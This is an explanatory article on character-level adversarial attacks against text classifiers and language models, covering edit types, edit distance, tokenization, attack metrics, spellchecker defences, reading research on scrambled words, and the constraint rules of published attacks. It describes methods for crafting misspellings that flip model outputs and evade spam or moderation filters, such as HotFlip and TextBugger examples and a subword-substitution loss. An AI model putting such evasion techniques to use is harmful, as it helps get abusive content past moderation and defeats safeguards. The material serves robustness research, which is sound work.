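# Spelling and readability constraints on character-level adversarial attacks

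## What is a character-level attack, and why are limits put on it?

A character-level adversarial attack searches for small letter changes in a text that make a language-processing model give a wrong output, while a person still reads the text as its writer meant it. The target is most often a text classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews, news topics, or spam and ordinary mail. Changing one letter can be enough, as Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed in *HotFlip* by changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news sentence about the township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier had labeled the original sentence as world news with 57% confidence, but it labeled the altered one as science and technology with 95% confidence.

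Character-level attacks were in use before this research began. Spammers misspell telltale words so that the filter misses them but the recipient can still understand the message. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) calls this a "longstanding real-world" problem, unlike adversarial images, which rarely appear outside academic work. People also use misspellings to evade internet censorship and, according to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), to get hate speech past moderation software. Researchers were studying evasion of spam filters by 2004. One early method padded spam with innocent words, but *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) points out that with enough of these words the message may stop being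 spam, in which case a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. Letter changes raise the same problem, because without some limit on them an attacker could "fool" any model by turning the text into a different text.

### The four edits and edit distance

Nearly all character-level attacks build on four edits: inserting a letter, deleting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbours. Pruthi and colleagues use the film-review sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier correctly labels positive. The deletion and the swap below are theirs, and each alone changed the label to negative. The insertion and the substitution were added here to illustrate the other two edits on the same sentence.

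| Edit | Example | Levenshtein distance | Distance when a swap counts as one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | downbeat → downbreat | 1 | 1 |
| Delete | downbeat → dwnbeat | 1 | 1 |
| Substitute | downbeat → downbest | 1 | 1 |
| Swap neighbours | beautiful → beuatiful | 2 | 1 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. This version is called Levenshtein distance, after the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965. It can be computed by comparing the first characters of the two strings. If they match, the distance is the same as the distance between the rest of the two strings. If they differ, the distance is 1 plus the smallest of the distances that remain after dropping the first character of both strings (a substitution), of the first string only (a deletion), or of the second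 only (an insertion). When one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

A swap of neighbouring letters counts as 2 under this definition. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same length, so a single insertion or deletion cannot turn one into the other, and they differ in two positions, so the change takes two substitutions. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds the swap as a fourth basic operation and counts it as 1. The choice affects results because attackers usually have to stay within a maximum distance. Gao and colleagues count a swap as 2 and allow a total distance of 30 per text, which is enough for substitutions in thirty words but swaps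 in only fifteen. In their comparison, swaps did less damage than the other edits at the same limit. Similarly, a limit of "distance one per word" allows swaps only in papers that count a swap as 1.

### Why a misspelling affects a model

Before a model processes text, software cuts the text into units and looks each one up in a fixed list (the vocabulary), which is the step where a misspelling causes harm. The software then replaces each unit with a vector, a row of numbers that the model learned in training.

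Older classifiers processed text as whole words and gave every word missing from their vocabulary the same entry, "unknown", usually written UNK. Gao and colleagues note that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a random edit almost always produces a string outside it. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) takes advantage of this by replacing "foolish" with "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish". A word-level model treats all three as the same unknown word, so if "foolish" carried the opinion of the sentence, the model can no longer detect it.

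Most current language models use subword tokens, which are pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose the pieces, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so common words become single tokens and rare strings stay in fragments. A model can therefore still take in a misspelled word, but as a different sequence of tokens. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, while "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly", and the rare token "sembly" may confuse some models. Splitting seems to hurt performance even without typos. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that on a variety of tasks models generally did better on inputs where no word was split, although texts with unusual words may also be harder for other reasons.

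*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence. It compares fourteen models trained with the same design and data but different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into pieces. Noise such as typos, scanning errors and stray spaces lowered accuracy on easy English questions by 15% on average, relative to the clean versions. One of the fourteen models works on single bytes, so it has no word pieces to break. It lost only 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%, but it lost 14% on noise, nearly the same as the average.

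Using units smaller than words can help an attacker who chooses typos deliberately. Pruthi and colleagues found subword and character-level classifiers more vulnerable than word-level ones. An attacker can do little to a word-level model except turn words into UNK, the unknown-word token, but each insertion, deletion or swap gives a subword or character-level model a new input that might cause an error. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined a classifier that builds its word vectors from letters. After they changed "talk" to "taln", the words nearest to the vector for "taln" included "tall", "tale" and "talent", and "talk" was not among the closest five.

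### Why text needs explicit rules

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where one number can do the limiting. An image is a list of pixel values, and the attacker may use any altered image $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

With $p = \infty$, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, people cannot see the difference, so there is no need to check whether the picture still shows the same thing.

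Letters can't be changed in such small steps. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) observes that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit also doesn't guarantee a small change of meaning. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of their fourteen models got it wrong. Edit distance treats "weak" and "wek" alike because each is one edit from "week", even though "weak" is a different word and "wek" is an obvious misspelling. This is why *AdaptDel* (2025), a work on guarantees against edits, describes edit distance as only a "syntactic surrogate" for keeping the meaning.

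Researchers limit which words an attacker may change, which letters within them, and how many edits each word or text may take. They commonly forbid changes to short words and to a word's first and last letters. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note that weaker constraints generally raise attack success but produce worse examples. Morris and colleagues measured this effect for attacks that replace words with synonyms. When they tightened the rules until human judges agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar check, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that one published attack had appeared better than another because its rules were looser. Under equal rules, the other attack's search method performed better. Misspellings need different rules from synonyms, but comparing attacks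 under unequal rules is misleading for both.

### Three aims behind the rules

The limits are meant to preserve the text's meaning, keep it easy to read, and make the changes look like ordinary typos. Papers often conflate these three aims.

If an attack changes a text's meaning, the original label may no longer be correct. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which is still fluent and unsuspicious but means something different. To guard against this, Ebrahimi and colleagues accept a letter change only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary. This rules out changing "week" to "weak", but a non-word can also be ambiguous. For example, *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) points out that "aut" is one edit from both "at" and "aunt".

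Ease of reading is a separate aim, since a reader may be able to work out the right sentence only with effort. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", also from Morris and colleagues, is still recognisable as Shakespeare but is harder to read. Roth and colleagues say that protecting a word's first and last letters serves this aim, as do limits on word length. Both rules draw on psychological studies suggesting that readers cope well when only a word's inner letters change.

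An attacker may also want the changes to look like accidental typos. Such attacks typically replace letters with ones from adjacent keys or use common misspellings such as "acheive". "MooP" is easy to read and its meaning is clear enough, but few people accidentally capitalize the last letter of a word. How much it matters that changes look accidental depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence may be unsuspicious in a kindergartner's homework but suspicious in an academic paper, and that readers of a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it and do not care.

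The aims of imitating ordinary typos and preserving meaning can conflict. For example, writing "weak" for "week" is a realistic typo but preserves the meaning poorly. Requiring every misspelling to be a non-word protects the meaning better, but a dictionary lookup then catches every error the attacker is allowed to make.

### Attack surface, success rate and robust accuracy

Once someone has fixed the rules, they define a set. Jones and colleagues write $B(x_i)$ for the permitted forms of the word $x_i$, normally including the word itself. The attack surface of a text $x$ with $L$ words is every combination of permitted forms:

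$$B(x) = \{(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i \in B(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The attack surface grows very fast with the number of words that may change. If only the five longer words of the film-review sentence may change, and each has 200 permitted forms, the attack surface contains $200^5$, or 320 billion, sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead limit edits across the whole text, allowing every string within $k$ edits of the original. For the same 60-character sentence and an alphabet of 30 characters, their upper bounds are 3,751 strings for one edit and about 14 million for two.

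The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model first got right for which the attack finds an altered text that it gets wrong. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } f(x)=y \text{ where the attack finds } x' \in B(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y}{\text{number of inputs with } f(x)=y}.$$

Many papers instead report accuracy under attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. Pruthi and colleagues found that one well-chosen character edit cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 90.3% to 45.8% on film reviews. The attack succeeded on $(90.3 - 45.8)/90.3$, or about 49%, of the reviews that the model got right before the edit.

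Robust accuracy is stricter. It is the share of inputs on which the model is right for every text in the attack surface, or, in the notation of Jones and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y] \Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the score for an input is 0 if even one misspelling in $B(x)$ makes the model wrong. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

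An attack that tries only some of the permitted texts may miss a misspelling that causes an error, so accuracy under that attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one-character attacks, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit until one worked, which guaranteed finding an error if there was one. For two-character attacks, they fixed the most promising first edit and then searched for a second. This takes far less computation but can miss pairs of edits that work only together. Widening $B(x)$ can never raise robust accuracy, because the minimum is then taken over more texts. Either measure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which edits were allowed.

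### The two roles of a spellchecker

One use of spellcheckers in this research is as a defence. A spellchecker $c$ corrects each input before it reaches the model $f$, so the system's answer is $f(c(x'))$. Pruthi and colleagues use a word recogniser for this, a model that guesses the intended word for each possibly misspelled one. The same recogniser can be used with several classifiers. Sperduti and Moreo report that correction before processing is common in industry, but argue that it does not solve the problem. There is no single standard form to correct towards ("labor" and "labour" are both right), and correction can erase dialect that a task needs. Clean texts also pass through the corrector, so its mistakes can harm ordinary users too.

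A spellchecker can also serve as a test of the attack. The researcher runs it over the altered text and, as Roth and colleagues describe it, checks whether the result still achieves the attacker's goal. The attack counts only if $f(c(x')) \neq y$. The calculation is the same as for the defence, but the spellchecker is now one of the rules of the attack and need not be part of any deployed system. A low success rate is a good result for the system when the spellchecker is a defence, but when it is a test, a low rate means that the attack relied on misspellings that software easily repairs.

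It also matters when the spellchecker is applied. If the attacker searches against the model alone and the spellchecker is added afterwards, misspellings survive only by luck. An attacker who searches with the spellchecker in place can look for words it gets wrong, and will generally find more of them. Surviving the spellchecker doesn't prove that a change is readable, either. A dictionary lookup accepts "weak" because it is a word, and a badly mangled string may be too garbled for either the spellchecker or the reader to work out.

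## How well do people read words whose inner letters are changed?

People usually understand words with swapped inner letters, but they read them more slowly. Swaps that move the first or last letter slow readers down more. This difference is the psychological basis for the boundary-letter rule, which forbids an attacker to change a word's first or last letter. However, the experiments covered a narrow range of misspellings, and an email that circulated in 2003 greatly exaggerated the finding.

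### From Rawlinson's thesis to the "Cambridge" email

Rawlinson (1976) ran about 36 small experiments with adults and children for *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, a PhD thesis at the University of Nottingham. One version kept the first and last letters of each word in place and randomized the order of the rest. Others kept the first two and last two letters, only the first two, or only the first four. Another replaced letters with x's, to compare misplaced letters with missing ones. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters "largely independently of position", while larger units matter only at the beginnings and endings of words. Reviewers rejected the papers Rawlinson wrote from the thesis. Rawlinson's later summary lists the conditions but gives no scores for them, so it doesn't show how much each kind of scrambling impaired reading.

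The work resurfaced in *Reibadailty* (Rawlinson, 1999), a letter to the magazine *New Scientist*. Rawlinson wrote that randomising the middle letters had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a whole page. The letter is itself partly scrambled, with words such as "puiltacibon" for "publication". But it keeps two letters fixed at each end of a word, while the boundary-letter rule keeps only one. This leaves 2,520 possible orders for the remaining letters of "publication", compared with 181,440 under the boundary-letter rule. Words of five letters or fewer can't change in Rawlinson's version.

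An email that appeared in September 2003 claimed that letter order doesn't matter as long as "the frist and lsat ltteer be at the rghit pclae", and credited "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". Other copies gave different credits. The version Grigg (2003) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list on 17 September, in *Simple inner transposition steganography*, mentioned only "an Elingsh uinervtisy". The Japan Times' *Why deos tihs haedilne mkae snsee* (2004) reports that Cambridge officials knew of no such findings. By then, linguists had traced the idea to Rawlinson. LINGUIST List's *Letter-order Study*, which summarizes their search, also mentions a 1958 article by Jerome Bruner and D. A. O'Dowd, who reportedly found that people had more trouble with words whose first or last letters had moved than with words whose middle letters had. Some copies of the email jokingly called the effect "typoglycemia",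 a blend of "typo" and "hypoglycemia" that is still used.

### Why the email is so easy to read

Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, wrote a commentary on the email. He calls its claim about first and last letters "clearly wrong" and shows why with three scrambled BBC news sentences that keep every word's first and last letters. One starts "A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont" and is fairly easy to read. Another, about "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" ("the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient"), is much harder. In the easy sentence, Davis moved letters only within their own half of the word, which the email's rule does not require.

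The email is easy to read for similar reasons. Eight of the fifteen words in its second sentence are intact, and most of these are short grammatical words such as "the" and "and", which show how the sentence is built. Most of the seven scrambled words are only slightly changed, despite the email's claim that the inner letters "can be a toatl mses". One swap of neighbouring letters repairs "rset", "toatl", "mses", "sitll" or "raed", and two repair "porbelm". Only "wouthit" is thoroughly mixed. Davis adds that "toatl" roughly keeps the sound of "total", whereas "ttaol" would not. Davis also notes that none of the scrambled forms is another English word and that the passage is predictable enough for readers to guess what comes next.

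Without these advantages the same rule produces much harder text. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later version of the commentary from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, changes the opening to "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". The letters have moved further, the sound has changed, and stray words such as "Arc" and "dim" distract the reader. Stollznow (2026), in *Sramcbled wrods*, scrambles the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 as "Salhal I cmorape tehe to a srmmeus day", although "Salhal" has an extra "a" and so isn't a pure scramble. Clive Tooth's sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which Davis reprints, could mean either that the sherpas had pitons and plates or that the shapers had points and pleats.

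These examples were chosen to be hard to read, just as the email's words may have been chosen to be easy. They show that the order of inner letters can matter, but measuring how much it usually matters takes an experiment.

### What a swap costs the reader

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of thirty University of Durham students as they read eighty sentences. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word (a noun, main verb or other word that carries meaning) longer than four letters. These words made up about 40% of the total. The swapped letters were inside the word, at its end or at its beginning.

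| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Extra time per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | | |
| Inside | probelm | 227 | 11% | about 0.07 seconds |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | about 0.21 seconds |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | about 0.33 seconds |

The last column is a rough estimate that assigns all the extra reading time to the changed words. By that estimate, an attack that swaps inner letters in one or two words would barely delay readers. Changing the first letter adds more than four times as much reading time as changing inner ones. Readers also made more fixations (pauses of the eye) when the swaps were harder, with 10.4 per normal sentence, 11.4 with inner swaps and 13.0 with swaps at the beginning of words.

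These results support the boundary-letter rule fairly directly, because the swaps at the beginning and end are the ones it forbids. They also suggest that protecting one letter at each end may be enough for this kind of edit. In the printed examples, every inner swap moves the second or second-to-last letter, which Rawlinson would have kept in place, yet reading slows by only 11%.

Even so, inner swaps slowed people down. This was the experiment's main finding, and the paper's full title ends with "There is a cost". Later papers can omit the slowdown. For example, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), which examines how the language model BERT handles scrambled words, cites the experiment as evidence that people can understand such words.

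Rayner and colleagues report high accuracy on comprehension questions, but half of the students said they had not understood a few words. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, tested comprehension more closely in twenty young adults and twenty adults aged 65 or over. They swapped letters in all words of five or more letters, about four words per sentence. Average accuracy on the questions was 94%, and was no lower for altered sentences than for normal ones, wherever the swap fell. Afterwards the participants reread the sentences and circled any word they did not understand. Thirty-one of the forty circled no swapped word, and nobody circled more than two. On average they circled nine of ten random strings such as "eoynam", so they were not simply accepting everything.

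The ranking of positions was the same as in 2006. Sentences with swaps at word endings took about 0.42 seconds longer to read than sentences with inner swaps, and swaps at word beginnings added a further 0.46 seconds. Warrington and colleagues then ran a second experiment, with new participants, in which each misspelled word corrected itself once the reader's eye had moved past it. The difference between end and inner swaps fell to 0.15 seconds, while sentences with beginning swaps still took 0.37 seconds longer than those with end swaps. Much of the delay from end swaps therefore seems to come from rereading.

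First and last letters appear to matter for different reasons. Inner letters are harder to pick out because they have neighbours on both sides, while an outer letter has a space on one side. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Eisler, who filled the spaces between words with # signs. The first letter kept its advantage over inner letters, but the last letter did not, so the last letter's importance appears to depend on the space after it. The first letter may help in another way, perhaps by narrowing down which words the reader considers.

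### Distance, context and word length

Swapping two neighbouring letters is the mildest kind of inner scramble. If the first and last letters of "problem" stay in place, the other five can be put in 119 wrong orders. The examples in the eye-tracking studies use two of these, "porblem" and "probelm", both made by swapping neighbours. How hard those are to read is weak evidence of how hard "pelborm" is, which the email's rule would also permit.

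Blythe, Johnson and colleagues, in *Reading transposed text*, varied the distance between the two swapped letters, both in sentences and in words shown alone. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, which reviews eye-tracking research, reports that adults looked longer at a word when the swapped letters were further apart, and when the swap involved a consonant and a vowel rather than two letters of the same type. The boundary-letter rule does not account for either difference, or for how a word is put together. Rayner and colleagues note that "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine" because its swap crosses the join between "sun" and "shine".

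The review *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* reports that people identify words with swapped letters more easily in a meaningful sentence than in isolation. It also reports that swaps at the beginning of a word hinder reading more when the word is rare. An attack on a product name or technical term in a short message could therefore hinder readers more than average, although these experiments did not test such messages.

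Some studies of context use priming, which is further removed from ordinary reading. Researchers flash a string of letters too briefly for people to notice, then time their response to a word. Davis describes an experiment by Manuel Perea and Stephen Lupker in which people recognised "USHER" faster after "uhser" than after "ushre", which fits the pattern for inner and outer letters. *Semantic predictability eliminates the transposed-letter effect* combined priming with word-by-word reading and found that the effect disappeared when the sentence made the word highly predictable. The readers never consciously saw the swapped letters, so this does not show that a predictable sentence makes a visible misspelling harmless.

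The evidence for leaving short words unchanged is mostly indirect. Davis plausibly argues that intact short words help people read the email, but the 2006 and 2019 experiments did not alter words of four letters or fewer, so they could not measure how changing them would affect reading. The usual minimum-length rule lets an attacker edit four-letter words, which include common grammatical words such as "from" and "with". Davis suggests that swapping the two middle letters of a four-letter word causes little difficulty, but warns that the swap sometimes makes another word, as with "salt" and "slat".

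### Substitutions, insertions and deletions

Most of this research concerns letters in the wrong order, but attackers also replace, add and remove letters. Replacement is considerably worse for readers. Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment by Keith Rayner and J. S. Kaiser that measured how much longer people took to read text with substituted letters:

| Position of the substitution | Similar-looking letters | Dissimilar letters |
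|---|---|---|
| Inside | 2 times normal ("pncblem") | 3 times normal ("prkylem") |
| End | 2 times normal ("problnc") | 3 times normal ("problky") |
| Beginning | 2.5 times normal ("qroblem") | 4 times normal ("fyoblem") |

By comparison, text in the slowest condition of the 2006 experiment, which swapped letters at the beginning of words, took about 1.6 times as long to read as normal text. The boundary-letter rule forbids "rpoblem" and allows "prkylem", yet "prkylem" belongs to the condition that slowed readers more. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two experiments were three decades apart and may have changed different shares of the words. Most of the 1975 examples also replace two letters, while an attack may replace only one.

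A different kind of test also showed that replacing letters disrupts a word more than swapping them. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, had people in a simulated car decide whether road signs showed real words. "Hihgway", which swaps two letters, was harder to reject than "Hifpway", which replaces them. Whether the original word was related to driving made no significant difference.

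The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains the advantage of swaps with a computer model in which readers gather evidence about a word until they have just enough to identify it. Someone who has made out the letters R, E, A and D, but not their order, might be looking at "read", "dear" or "dare". If the R is clearly first and the D clearly last, only "read" fits, so the reader doesn't need to know the order of the middle letters. A substitution replaces one of the letters this process relies on with a misleading one.

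The 1975 figures also give less support to protecting the last letter. Replacing final letters slowed readers no more than replacing inner ones, whether or not the new letters looked similar to the originals. Replacing inner letters had an advantage only in comprehension, which held up when they were replaced with similar-looking letters and fell in every other condition. Readers were faster when the first letter was protected, with both kinds of replacement.

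None of these experiments tested insertions or deletions. An insertion keeps all the original letters, so it might be easier to read than a substitution. Insertions and deletions both change the word's length, which Rawlinson counted among the clues that readers use. The email contains one example of insertion, "rscheearch", which is "research" with an extra "c" and "h". Davis transcribes it as "researcher" in one place and "research" in another.

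The evidence for the boundary-letter rule is strongest for swaps of neighbouring letters, where it concerns ease of reading more than meaning. Participants in the study by Warrington and colleagues understood "rpoblem" about as well as "porblem" but took longer to read it. They also had help that the targets of an attack may not get. The instructions warned them that some words would be mixed up, and the researchers had excluded any swap that produced a real word or crossed a boundary between word parts, like the one in "sunshine". All forty participants were native English speakers with no history of reading impairment.

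## What exactly do the rules allow and forbid?

The reading experiments support protecting a word's outer letters mainly against swaps of neighbouring letters. Researchers who design attacks extend that protection to insertions, deletions and substitutions, and add their own limits. These limits vary so much that when two attacks both keep the first and last letters, one can permit thousands of times as many texts as the other.

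### Where the rules come from

An early version of these rules comes from research on spelling correction. In *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recover the intended words from damaged text. They scrambled a word's inner letters ("Cmbarigde"), deleted one of them ("Camridge") or inserted a new one ("Cambpridge"), and never changed the first or last letter. They left out words of three letters or fewer and words containing digits, such as "1980s". The damage was random, so this was not yet an attack.

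*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) used similar rules to test translation software, again with random changes. It illustrates four kinds of misspelling with the word "noise": a swap of neighbouring letters ("nosie"), an inner scramble ("nisoe"), a full scramble ("iones") and a keyboard typo, which replaces one letter with an adjacent key ("noide"). The swap and the inner scramble keep the first and last letters in place, but the full scramble can move them and the keyboard typo can replace either one.

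Swaps and inner scrambles require a word of at least four letters, because a three-letter word has only one inner letter. Belinkov and Bisk write that they leave such short words alone "by necessity". Other papers apply the same minimum to edits that don't require it. An attacker can easily replace or delete the middle letter of "was", so forbidding it is a choice about readability.

Belinkov and Bisk also doubted the boundary-letter rule, and they included the full scramble because they knew of no strong results on the importance of the outer letters. But in the 2006 eye-tracking experiment they cite, swapping outer letters slowed readers more than swapping inner ones, so their doubt is more reasonable when applied to understanding than to reading speed.

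Their paper contains another kind of rule, which permits only misspellings that people have actually made. They collected these from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. The French list covers 65,156 words, with an average of 2.7 errors each. Such a list needs no rule about letter positions, but it can include errors that change the meaning. Most of the French edits corrected accents, wrongly chosen homophones or verb endings.

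### The rule sets side by side

Later papers set rules for attackers who choose their edits to cause errors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took five of these rules from work by Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues, and named them the Pruthi-Jones constraints. An attacker who follows them keeps every word's first and last letters, leaves words under four characters unchanged, edits no word more than once, and uses only lowercase English letters.

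Some later work kept the rules broad. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) built the Zéroe benchmark from ten kinds of random change. They wanted the list to be as inclusive as possible, provided people could still read the altered text.

| Rule set | Permitted changes | First and last letters | Words spared | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaguchi and colleagues | Inner scramble, insertion, deletion | Kept | Three letters or fewer; words with digits | One kind of change in every other word |
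| Belinkov and Bisk, swap and inner scramble | Swap, inner scramble | Kept | Under four letters | One swap or scramble in every other word |
| Belinkov and Bisk, full scramble and keyboard typo | Full scramble, keyboard substitution | Free | None | One scramble or substitution in every word |
| Li and colleagues (TextBugger) | Inserted space, deletion, swap, look-alike or keyboard substitution, replacement with a similar word | Kept in deletions and swaps | For swaps, four letters or fewer; for inserted spaces, six or more | No fixed number, but the text must stay similar in meaning |
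| Pruthi and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, swap, keyboard substitution | Kept | Under four letters; stopwords | One or two per text, in different words |
| Jones and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, swap, substitution of any letter | Kept | None | Up to one in every word |
| Eger and Benz (Zéroe) | Ten kinds, including scrambles, added symbols and missing vowels | Depends on the change | Depends on the change | 20%, 50% or 80% of words |
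| Abad Rocamora and colleagues (Pruthi-Jones constraints) | Insertion, deletion, substitution, in lowercase letters | Kept | Under four characters | Up to one per word |

Jones and colleagues allow changes to short words, so they do not follow all five rules, although the name "Pruthi-Jones" suggests that both papers do. Their examples of permitted misspellings include "thae" for "the" and "wis" and "waas" for "was". Another of their examples turns the two-letter word "at" into "aut".

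The five constraints also leave out two limits set by Pruthi and colleagues. One restricts substitutions to adjacent keyboard keys. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote. The other protects stopwords, which are very common and mostly grammatical words. Stopword lists usually include "from" and "with", which are long enough to pass a four-letter minimum, so an attacker may edit "with" under the Pruthi-Jones constraints but not under the rules of Pruthi and colleagues.

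Swaps cause another mismatch. Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues count a swap as one edit. The attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues inserts, deletes or replaces one character at a time, so it needs two replacements to turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful". The rule against editing a word twice forbids this.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare seven character-level attacks and mark only the one by Pruthi and colleagues as following all five constraints. HotFlip's example "mooP" breaks two constraints, because it changes the last letter and uses a capital. TextBugger's "fo0lish" breaks only the constraint about lowercase letters, and "folish" breaks none.

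Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider the constraints unrealistic, partly because they forbid adding or removing spaces, which happens in real attacks. They also argue that the rules protect the meaning of every word, although classification requires only that the sentence as a whole keep its meaning. This argument is good when applied to a long review in which many words express the same opinion, but much weaker for "the movie was miserable", because a reader who cannot make out "miserable" cannot tell what the reviewer thought.

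### Differences between edits, and between rules and examples

TextBugger sets a different limit for each type of edit. It inserts spaces only into words of fewer than six characters, because a space could split a longer word into two legitimate words. It swaps inner letters only in words of more than four letters, although a four-letter word has two that could be swapped. It also replaces letters with similar-looking characters, such as "0" for "o", or with letters from adjacent keys, and it does not exempt the first and last letters from these substitutions.

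Some of the printed examples break these rules. "F oolish", "awfull y" and "clich es" each have a space inserted into a seven-letter word. Another example swaps the last two letters of a four-letter swear word, which breaks both the length limit and the rule against moving the last letter. A published success rate may therefore not reflect exactly the rules stated beside it.

Eger and Benz likewise set separate minimum word lengths for different attacks. They allow a full scramble in words of two or more letters and an inner scramble in words of three or more, although an inner scramble cannot alter a three-letter word. They also insert symbols or remove the last letter only in words of at least three letters. When they remove vowels, they skip words of three letters or fewer and words made up entirely of vowels, which would disappear.

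Removing a word's last letter, as in "harmles", breaks the boundary-letter rule. Eger and Benz justify it by arguing that people easily predict a word's ending from its beginning. In the reading experiments, swapping letters at the end of a word slowed readers more than swapping letters inside it, but this was not true when letters were replaced.

### Minimum length and unchanged length

The phrase "length constraint" can refer to two unrelated rules. A minimum-length rule limits which words an attacker may edit, while a length-preserving rule requires the edited word to have as many letters as the original. Changing "movie" to "moviie" satisfies a four-letter minimum but makes the word longer. Changing "was" to "wis" preserves the length but violates the minimum, because "was" has only three letters.

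A rule that keeps length fixed bans insertions and deletions but not substitutions, swaps or scrambles. In the table above, every rule set except Belinkov and Bisk's allows some insertions or deletions, which the eye-tracking experiments did not test.

Some recent tests of language models use length-preserving edits without protecting particular words or letters. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) gives each character a set probability of being replaced by a random letter, digit or punctuation mark. In a second version, the replacement comes from an adjacent key on the keyboard. Both versions can change the first character of a word or any character in a very short word.

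*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses only adjacent-key substitutions and doubled letters as typos. The paper states that it uses no insertions, but changing "a" to "aa" counts as one under edit distance. Its main restriction is on where typos may appear in the prompt. In programming tasks, they appear only in the docstring, the plain-language description of what the code should do, so that they do not damage the code itself.

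An attack can also build a preference for unchanged length into its search. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) does this with an attack that replaces subword tokens. The method first picks the words that most influence the model's answer and splits each into at least three pieces. It then searches for replacements for the middle pieces. It keeps the first and last pieces, so the word's outer letters stay in place without a separate rule. For example, "Dallas" splits into "da", "ll" and "as", and replacing "ll" with "11" gives "da11as".

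During the search, the method does not commit to one replacement. It assigns a probability to every piece in the model's vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities step by step to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{vis}} + 2\,\ell_{\text{len}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{len}} = \sum_{i} \left| \bar{l}_i - l_i \right| .$$

The term $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and $\ell_{\text{vis}}$ is smaller when the new piece looks like the original. In the length penalty $\ell_{\text{len}}$, $l_i$ is the length of the original piece and $\bar{l}_i$ is the average length of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the original piece has two letters, and the search gives 75% probability to a two-letter candidate and 25% to a three-letter one. The average length is 2.25, so the penalty is 0.25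 and adds 0.5 to the total.

The search can still choose a longer piece if it misleads the model enough to outweigh the length penalty. Because the penalty depends on average length, equal probabilities for a one-letter and a three-letter piece incur no penalty when the original has two letters, although neither piece preserves the length.

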